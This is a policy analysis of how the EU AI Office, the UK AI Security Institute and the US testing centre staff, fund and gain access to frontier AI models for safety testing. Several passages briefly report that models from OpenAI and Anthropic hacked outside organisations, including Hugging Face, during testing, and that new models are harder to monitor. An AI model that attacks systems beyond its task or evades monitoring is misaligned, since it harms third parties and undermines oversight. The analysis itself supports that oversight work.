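In September 2026 a Czech website briefly reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission to raise its staff from 36 to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). The 160 is easy to mistake for a target for the whole Office, which already has more than 140 people and had planned to reach about 160 by the end of 2025. On that reading, the think tanks would be asking for only about 20 more people.

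They almost certainly mean a much larger increase. Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The increase should therefore be measured from the safety unit's 36 people, or at most from the 71 in both enforcement units.

The unit would have to grow from 36 people at the start of October 2026 to 160 at the start of 2030. That is a net gain of 124 people in 39 months, or about 3.2 a month. It would also have to replace everyone who leaves. The Commission does not appear to publish a departure rate, so this estimate uses an assumed rate of 15% a year. If the unit grows steadily, it would average 98 people over the period and lose about 1.2 a month (98 × 0.15 ÷ 12), so it would have to hire about 4.4 people a month.

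| Starting staff | Deadline | Net gain needed per month | Hires needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Start of 2030 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 36 | End of 2030 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 71 | Start of 2030 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 71 | End of 2030 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The 40 posts planned for 2027 work out to 3.3 hires a month. That pace would be just enough to meet the easiest version of the target, which counts both units and sets the deadline at the end of 2030, but only if the Commission kept it up every year. It would be too slow for the safety unit to meet the target alone, even if that unit received all 40 posts. The unit would end 2027 with fewer than 70 people and would then have to grow by almost four a month, after departures, for two years.

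The required pace of hiring depends a good deal on the assumed departure rate. At 25% a year, the safety unit would have to hire 5.2 people a month to reach 160 by the start of 2030. People who start in 2027 would reach the six-year contract limit in 2033, and the Commission would then have to replace many of them at once unless it had moved them into permanent jobs.

The UK institute added about four technical staff a month, net of departures, for 15 months. The Commission could hire at a similar pace, but it would have to do so for more than three years and from a much smaller pool.

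### Borrowed experts and their other employers

A body that cannot hire enough people can use outside experts. The AI Act gives the Office a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. They can warn the Office about risks from a model, and the Office can appoint them to carry out evaluations. The panel had recently held its first meeting when the enforcement powers began in August 2026. It also has to advise national authorities that ask, according to the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

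The panel's sixty experts outnumber the whole safety unit, but they have other jobs. If each gave the Office two days a month, the panel would supply 120 working days a month, about as much as six full-time employees. Panel members are best used for short, specialised questions, such as whether a model's advice on a dangerous virus is correct, and are a poor substitute for engineers who maintain testing software every day.

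Secondments bring in people who can work full time, and the UK institute still uses them, but secondees go back to their employers. Someone on loan from an AI company would see a competitor's unreleased model and then return to their own company. A secondee from a university or non-profit poses less risk, but their employer may receive grants or testing contracts from AI companies.

Fellowships can widen the pool of technical staff for all employers. The Astra Fellowship, whose relaunch Wallich now manages, trains AI safety researchers and makes it easier for employers to find them. But fellows still need jobs after their training, and companies as well as governments can hire them.

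Contractors suit work with a clear specification, such as building a set of hacking problems to test AI models. They often work for developers too, because developers are the largest buyers of such tests. Wout Schellaert carried out safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023 and joined the AI Office in early 2025, though he has since left. That experience was presumably one reason the office hired him, and a strict rule against any past link with a developer would have excluded him.

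Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff, so a conflict-of-interest rule that banned everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the best candidates. A more workable rule would bar people from working on their former employer's models for a fixed period and require them to declare shares and paid work. According to the Commission's call, the advertised posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules are easier to enforce on employees than on panel members, whose main income comes from elsewhere.

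The Office also has an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. Conflicts of interest matter less there because nobody expects the members to be neutral, but the forum cannot supply testers. Setting it up also took a long time. The Commission closed the call for members in September 2025, and in April 2026 civil-society groups were still protesting about the delay, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

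### Signs that a body cannot hire

Vacant senior posts are the sign of hiring difficulty that is easiest to see from outside. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* warned that the Office had been without a head of AI safety and a lead scientific adviser for just over 100 days. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Office, also managed the safety unit until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over the unit in January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety.

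His appointment is less worrying than it may look, because a head of unit spends much of the time on budgets, recruitment and procedure, and someone who knows the Commission may get posts approved faster than a famous scientist would. But the scientific judgement has to come from others, such as Abate and Simon Möller, a former Google employee who leads on AI safety in the unit. If either leaves and is not replaced, the risk is much greater than in a unit led by a scientist.

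In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its job site, including a research director, an engineering lead and the head of a research team. Several, including the research director post, were invitations to express interest, which can mean a search for one particular person or a standing list of possible candidates. Leung has left the technology post, and the time the institute takes to name successors will be a better guide to how well it is filling its gaps than the number of advertisements.

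Repeated calls for applicants are similarly ambiguous, because a growing body also advertises often. Comparing the number of posts a body planned to fill with the number of staff it gained is more useful. In 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. In mid-2026 Virkkunen still put the figure at "more than 140". The Office had therefore grown by perhaps half as much as planned, over a longer period, because of slow hiring, departures or both.

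It would be sensible for the EU AI Office to rely on panel members for its early evaluations. The UK institute also began with mostly borrowed tests and later built its own. It would be a bad sign if, several years later, outsiders were still designing and running the Office's evaluations and nobody on its own staff could repeat the work.

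## Budgets and computing power

Neither the US centre nor the EU AI Office, with its 40 planned posts, can be sure of next year's funding. Congress gave the US centre $10 million in each of its first three fiscal years, but the centre does not know the next amount until Congress votes. The UK institute has about £66 million ($88 million) a year, and the government has promised it several years of funding.

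### What each body has received

The table gives all sums in US dollars, with pounds converted at $1 to £0.7472, the rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| When | Body | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK institute (as taskforce) | $134 million (£100 million) | Start-up money with a wider purpose than testing |
| Fiscal 2024 | US centre | $10 million | One year |
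| Fiscal 2025 | US centre | $10 million, plus part of a loan | One year |
| 2025 | UK institute | $321 million (£240 million) | Several years, at about $88 million a year |
| Fiscal 2026 | US centre | $10 million, plus about $5 million of the loan | One year |
| 2026 | EU AI Office | $8 million to $17 million a year | Estimate, salaries only |
| October 2026 | UK institute | $161 million (£120 million) extra | Period unclear |
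| Fiscal 2027 | US centre | $27 million | Request to Congress |

The first British sum is hard to compare with the others because testing was only a small part of its purpose. The 2025 settlement of £240 million is a better measure. An opinion column in Mint gives that total and an annual figure of £66 million, which the institute also publishes. At that rate the settlement would last a little over three and a half years.

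The finance ministry announced the latest increase on 24 October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). Press reports put the increase at £120 million but don't specify how many years it covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year ($142 million), and over two years to £126 million ($169 million). The timing fits the idea that funding rises after political attention does. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to concern about security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

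The American fiscal year starts in October, so the centre's first had begun a month before Harris announced the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. For 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress allotted "up to" $10 million to the centre but "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research as a whole.

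The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, which brought the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million. NIST counts $11 million as the centre's base for 2027. Without an increase, the centre's budget would fall by about a quarter when the loan ends.

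At the salaries in its job postings, the EU AI Office's 140 or so staff would cost between $8 million and $17 million a year. This is a rough minimum for the office's spending, since it excludes pensions, offices, contractors and computers. The total could be much higher, so the estimate doesn't show whether the EU spends more or less than the US government on comparable work.

### Yearly and multi-year money

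Hiring permanent staff commits an employer to years of salary, and cloud companies usually charge less to customers who commit for a year or more. A government body with a multi-year budget can make both commitments. A US federal agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet approved, and Congress often approves budgets late.

In fiscal 2026, the centre could not be sure of its full budget until half the year had gone. The year began on 1 October 2025, and Congress finished voting on the centre's funding on 15 January 2026, after a record-long government shutdown. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending the money on 27 March. Stopgap budgets usually keep existing work going during such delays, but new projects often have to wait.

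For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $27 million, including $16 million of new money that NIST planned to use to create 34 posts, mostly for AI researchers, evaluation scientists and engineers. NIST expected to publish eight test reports instead of four in 2027, and 12 instead of five in 2029. But the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill (2026) is dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention the centre.

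In the spring, lawyers writing in Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) predicted that stopgap budgets would run into the autumn and perhaps into the next Congress. If they do, NIST may have to wait months to fill the 34 posts. Such a delay is harder on a small body that is trying to grow than on a laboratory with a stable staff.

The evidence that a longer budget settlement produces faster growth is weaker than the argument for it. Much of the UK institute's growth up to August 2025 came before the 2025 settlement or very soon after it. NIST has run laboratories for more than a century under a government that budgets year by year. The US centre's income was quite predictable for three years but very small, since $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads.

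The administration could give the centre more money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST has discretion over roughly 70% of the $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy tests from the centre. But taking money from the laboratories would be painful. Gates and Szakal reported in June that the House bill would cut the laboratories' funding from $843.9 million to $725.4 million.

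### What a fully funded American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress started from the tasks that the government had given the centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the renamed centre. It grouped them into four lines of work and estimated how many people each would need, speaking to members of leading evaluation organisations and comparing its figures with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. It then multiplied the number of people by a salary of $195,200, and by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a multiplier it took from NIST's accounts.

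This method produced two scenarios. With $26 million a year, a limited centre could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for critical risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, and write baseline standards, but it could do little work with industry or foreign partners. With $84 million, a fully equipped centre could carry out all its tasks and test more models more often.

| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost |
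|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Building evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running evaluations and monitoring AI | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | About $13 million |
| Other overheads | About $6 million |
| Contracts and grants | About $7 million |
| Computing | About $6 million |

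The last four rows are a reconstruction from the Institute for Progress's percentages. It adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. Staff then account for about 77% of the budget, enough for roughly 185 people. The reconstruction is approximate, because it gives about one support worker for every four other employees, while the institute describes one for every six to ten.

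Of the $84 million, about $62 million would pay for building and running evaluations, including their share of support and overheads, and part of that would go to standards. A government that wanted only technical capacity could therefore spend less.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The Institute for Progress expects finished evaluations to last many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. The UK institute's experience suggests otherwise, since its short hacking tasks became too easy for the newest models. If tests need replacing every year or two, the centre would have to keep the engineers who build them. The think tank also admits that its flat salary understates the cost of senior technical staff, although it overstates the pay of administrators.

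NIST's plan for the extra $16 million divides the money differently. Salaries and benefits take $5.1 million, or about 32%. Research contracts take $3 million, other outside services $2.1 million, communications and utilities $1.9 million, and equipment $1.8 million. Part of the apparent difference arises because the Institute for Progress counts many running costs as part of each employee's cost. NIST's plan has no separate line for computing.

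Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the centre into law, gave a similar estimate without publishing a calculation. In July 2026 he said that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill offered $20 million. He had proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. By November a bill he co-wrote included $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even if it passes, Congress would normally still have to appropriate the money in its yearly spending bills.

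The figures of $84 million and $100 million and the UK institute's $88 million are closer to one estimate of the cost than three, because the Institute for Progress used the UK institute as a benchmark and Obernolte gave no breakdown. The think tank also advocates for more funding. In April 2026 it signed a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and the centre.

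The paper calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. This is its most dramatic comparison but its least useful, because a test of GPT-6 Astra costs about the same whether a large or a small country pays for it. The cost of testing depends much more on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests than on the size of the economy.

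### Why testing needs computing power and secure machines

Testing a model takes computing power even when the developer runs it on its own servers, and somebody has to pay for the tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts at "The Last Ones" with the minimum of 30 million tokens each would cost $1,500.

Computing costs rise quickly with the number of tests. Running 100 tasks of that size ten times each would cost $150,000 for one model and $1.5 million for ten, well within the roughly $6 million that the Institute for Progress allows for computing. Giving the models ten times as many tokens to see whether they improved would raise the cost to $15 million, about two and a half times that allowance. Evaluators also have to try different supporting software around a model to find its best performance, so one run is rarely enough.

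If anyone can download a model, testers can run it on their own machines. This matters most for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because sending sensitive questions about weapons to a foreign developer's servers could reveal what a government knows and what worries it. Running the model privately avoids this risk but requires expensive chips and engineers who can operate them.

Governments that test models' hacking ability also need secure machines on a closed network with no internet access, because the models can attack other systems. Obernolte made his case for more money the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million in British government funding for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

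The UK institute's access to computing power is the best documented, although the £1.5 billion it cites is the value of the public machines, not of its share of them. Ministers promised the institute access in late 2023, but Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, did not fully open until July 2025, about 20 months later. The institute was able to publish its first tests 14 months before that opening because it was putting questions to models that companies already ran on their own servers, which did not require a national supercomputer.

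The US centre can draw on other parts of government. The Institute for Progress expects it to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and to use government data and testing environments. Sharing machines saves money, but the centre then has to fit its tests around the priorities of larger departments. This is a particular problem before a release, when testers may have only a few weeks.

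Buying tokens is a reasonable way for the EU AI Office to start. The $1.5 million in the example above is between a tenth and a fifth of the office's estimated payroll, and the office would not have to buy any chips. It would still need secure machines for dangerous tests and staff who can maintain them.

A body can also pay outside researchers to do some of the work. The UK institute ran a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government. That is enough for at least 25 projects, and the researchers bring their own laboratories and often their own computers. The institute can probably afford this. If its staff of about 250 cost an average of £120,000 each, including pensions, they would take up £30 million of its £66 million a year.

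### Company credits

AI companies can offer governments computing power much faster than a ministry can buy it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million ($268 million) to the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. According to details reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits (prepaid use of its models), along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

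The offer of credits costs the government little, and it may cost the companies little too. The companies probably value the credits at the price customers pay, which can be well above the cost of running the model, so the headline sum is a poor measure of what they are giving up. The government also can't use the credits to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment.

Credits make the lab dependent on the companies that issue them, because the lab can spend each company's credits only on that company's models. Its researchers will build software around those models and get used to their strengths and faults. When the credits run out, the government will have to pay for access, persuade the companies to renew the credits, or rebuild the software for another model. Replacing all the credits at full price would cost twice as much as the government is putting in. Having two rival suppliers gives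 the lab some protection, but less if each project relies on only one.

For a lab that uses AI to develop vaccines, this is an ordinary risk of relying on suppliers. The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from the UK institute. Its stated mission does not include judging the safety of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, though Eastern Eye notes that details of its remit have yet to emerge. If the lab began to advise ministers on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be judging the companies that supply most of its computing.

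People also move between government and the AI companies. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, an Anthropic executive who was formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, welcomed the lab. His move is a reason to publish the deal's terms, though it is not evidence of a bad deal. The terms to publish include when the credits expire and whether the companies can withdraw them or see what researchers ask their models.

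The US centre could also come to depend on company money. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropists could support the centre's partnerships and fellowships. OpenAI has also called for more money for the centre, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, which relays an Associated Press report. Public money would be safer. Company money might reasonably pay for training or conferences, but testers who depend on it for their core work have a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

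A testing body can accept free access to an unreleased model, which it usually cannot get any other way, and still pay for its own computing. In the example above, the tokens for testing ten models cost $1.5 million, less than 2% of the UK institute's annual budget. The same bill would be 15% of the US centre's yearly appropriation, so the centre would find it much harder to refuse free computing credits.

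## Access to models and legal powers

A testing body can get access to a frontier model through an agreement with the developer or through a law that obliges the developer to provide it. An agreement takes months to arrange and the developer can end it at any time, while a law takes years to pass. The UK institute and the US centre both had access to unreleased models about ten months after their governments announced the two bodies. The European Commission gained the power to demand access 63 months after it proposed the AI Act.

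### What the voluntary agreements cover

The American agreements have clearer terms than the British arrangements. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed them in August 2024, NIST announced that the centre would receive major new models before and after public release and planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The UK institute relies on a promise nine companies made at the Bletchley summit and on its working relationships with individual developers. In both countries, testers usually have only a few weeks with an unreleased model.

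The rules on publishing test results are harder to establish. The UK institute's first published results disguised the models' names. Its later reports named Claude 3.5 Sonnet within four weeks of its announcement and Mythos within one week. These cases suggest that testers may name a model once its developer has announced it, and that they say nothing publicly about it until then. It is unclear whether a developer could veto a finding.

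Voluntary access gave Britain a large lead in the Mythos case. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites Politico's interviews that month with officials at eight European cybersecurity agencies. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that the British institute had tested Mythos and had already acted on the results, though without details it is hard to judge how much changed.

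Five months later, the UK institute did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1, according to one anonymous person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The article gives no reason. If the source is right, one of the most experienced testing teams in any government went without a frontier model and had no legal power to demand it.

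### The EU's powers, article by article

The EU has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, ranging from requesting documents to imposing fines. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its own work.

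Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can demand access through an API (a connection that lets software send questions to a model) or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

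The European Commission set out what access means in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, 13 days before the powers began. Officials can ask for the model's weights (the numbers a developer sets by training it), access to the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. This is an advantage over testing on a company's servers by agreement, because test questions stay private only if the developer doesn't record them.

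To address conflicts of interest, the same regulation requires the Commission, when appointing an outside expert, to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract counts against candidates but does not automatically exclude them, which is sensible given how few people can do the work. The provider can object to a particular expert, but must give reasons.

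If a test reveals a problem, the European Commission can act under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, or to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it appears at first sight that the provider broke the rules.

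The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines to enforce all of this, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% for providers that withhold information or access, but the current text has a single maximum for all offences. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

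These articles do not make testing before release routine. The Commission has to give a reason for each evaluation, and a company can refuse access to its model if it is willing to pay a fine. But according to the European Commission, providers must tell it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Office should know about these models in advance.

Politicians also disagree about whether the powers cover models still in development. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase, according to The New Indian Express. Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even on Regnier's reading, officials could act on an unreleased model only after something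 had gone wrong, whereas testing is meant to find problems earlier.

### Sixty-three months from proposal to powers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The table counts whole months from that day. Dates after the law's adoption come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
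|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states agree on its content | December 2023 | 31 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can demand access and fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | 63 |

Lawmaking took a little over three years, and the Act then delayed enforcement of its rules on models for another two. In the second of those two years, providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not punish breaches. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision during that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

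The full 63 months somewhat overstates how long a government needs to gain powers over frontier models, because the 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. Counted from the December 2023 agreement, the process takes almost 32 months, still about three times as long as the British or the Americans took to get access by asking for it.

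### The first requests

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents companies that have to answer such requests, gives 24 August. If he is right, the Office first used its new powers 22 days after they took effect. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

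The Office sent two sets of letters. One required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright law. These companies had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The other set dealt with safety and security, and Virkkunen has reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received letters. The Office asked about protection against theft and misuse, monitoring after release, and evaluations by independent outsiders. Asking about outside evaluations was a good choice for an Office with few testers, because the answers show which companies already let other people check their models.

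In November the European Commission asked for more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked outside organisations during testing, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

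These questions are evidence that the Office is using its powers, but only the ones that need the least technical skill, because officials can send a letter and read the reply without running a test. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three non-profits pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example about computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its letters with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. By late November there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92.

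### Why the EU waited five months for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing its successor, Mythos 5. Press accounts differ on how long the wait was because they start counting at different points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from when selected partners received Mythos 5. Bloomberg counts a little over three months from Anthropic's first offer to ENISA in late May.

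For about the first seven weeks, the EU had no offer of access. Anthropic had chosen 12 American companies and about 40 other organisations for the preview. According to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, the company wanted to add several dozen more, but White House officials refused, citing security concerns. The Commission sent officials to San Francisco to argue for access.

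After Anthropic made an offer, the two sides argued about the terms. One open question was how much access Anthropic would get to European computer systems while the EU used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which cites the *Financial Times*. This is a reasonable worry for a cybersecurity agency, which could expose its own weak points to a foreign company.

Then, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national-security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including the security company Dragos, kept the preview, but that the order cut off ENISA. ENISA probably did not have access yet, since the Commission said about two weeks later that the invitation had not led to access. The White House eventually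 eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos.

Virkkunen had told members of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, as Pisonero Hernández reported. If the EU had had its powers in April, they would have removed some of the obstacles but not the largest ones.

| Cause of the delay | When | Would the EU's powers have removed it? |
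|---|---|---|
| Anthropic chose who got the preview | April to late May | Only if the model counted as being on the EU market |
| White House opposed adding users | By May | No |
| Anthropic and the EU argued over terms | Late May to September | Mostly |
| US government suspended foreign access | June, with effects into the summer | No |

The doubt about April arises because the Act covers providers that place a model on the EU market. Mythos Preview went mainly to American companies, and the British government was the only known user outside the United States. Anthropic could have argued that the Commission had no authority over a model it wasn't offering in the EU.

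The powers would have been most useful in the argument over terms, because the Commission could have set a deadline and a level of access by decision, leaving Anthropic much less room to bargain. But the Commission also wanted European banks and infrastructure companies to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own defences. Article 92 would not have given them access, because it covers evaluations by the Commission and its experts.

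The EU's powers are weak against the US government. If American law forbids Anthropic to share a model with foreigners, the company will probably comply even if the EU fines it for doing so. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted to the news agency AFP that the same problem could arise again, according to The New Indian Express.

In September, 39 days after its powers began to apply, the Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5. Its spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a legal demand. He also confirmed that ENISA would not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1, even though the Commission's powers were in force. It may have decided not to use them, or doubted that they covered the model.

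BDM adds that ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the same date. Access therefore depends on the developer as well as the US government, so a government building capacity would be wise to have agreements with several developers.

### Why Britain has no statute

The UK has come close to giving its institute a legal right of access to models. In 2023, ministers decided against making it a regulator. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election then promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. After winning, Labour said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, that it would seek suitable legislation. Ilott and Leung were expecting a statutory footing that November, but two years later no law had followed.

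The most likely reason ministers held off on legislation is that voluntary access kept working. They could point to an institute that had tested Mythos before any other government body outside the United States, so a bill would have taken up parliamentary time to secure access they already had. Companies might also have become less open with testers who could punish them.

Relations with the United States probably matter too, because most companies a British law would bind are American and President Trump firmly opposes regulating them. The EU official who spoke to AFP said that even the EU might hesitate to use its full powers on American companies, because it depends on their technology. Britain has a smaller market to bargain with than the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic may supply up to two-thirds of the value of its new biosecurity lab.

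In November 2026 the Prime Minister sent a two-page letter on AI to the MPs who chair the House of Commons' select committees (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The letter placed no duty on companies, so a developer could still refuse the institute access without breaking any British law on frontier models.

The case for a statute became stronger in 2026. If the account of Mythos 5.1 is correct, the institute has already gone without access to a frontier model once, and the next refusal could come during an emergency. A short law could give it a right to test models sold in Britain without changing the rest of its work. But such a law would not override an American export order, so it might not have changed the outcome for Mythos 5.1.

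### American orders and state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 also leaves access voluntary. Developers may let government agencies examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly review of American policy. A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

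The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine.

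That proposal is good, although an extra check would take up some of the 30 days. A government body can learn a lot in a month if its tests are ready to run, but not if it has to write new ones for each model. Because the benchmarks are secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the government has such tests ready.

The US government did compel a developer that same month, when the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. The government can therefore restrict access to a model on national-security grounds, but it has no general power to test models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the House of Representatives on 23 July, would partly fill this gap by requiring developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In September, Obernolte hoped for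 a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The bill would move the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. State officials need little testing skill to enforce those laws. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, adds a requirement to register with the state. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by independent third parties, according to Mondaq. Audits let a state oversee developers without hiring its own testers, but officials who cannot repeat an audit have to trust its results. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors also have a reason to please them.

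### Should powers wait for expertise?

Some opponents of new AI laws argue that governments don't know enough to write them. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). He wants any regulation to be a partnership with the industry.

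The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The AI law that the Commission proposed in 2021 had no rules for the kind of model that most worried governments two years later. When the Commission gained its powers, the unit that would have to use them had 36 people. A regulator that understands little about AI can demand the wrong documents, miss what matters in those it receives and give the public false confidence.

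Legislators need to create a body that can test AI models, but they don't need to know how to test one themselves. They set up regulators for medicines and aircraft without that kind of expertise. The EU also left many technical details for later, and the Commission wrote its rules on weights and logging in 2026, after the AI Office had dealt with developers for two years. Governments that wait until they are as qualified as the companies may wait forever, because the companies can pay several times more for the same people.

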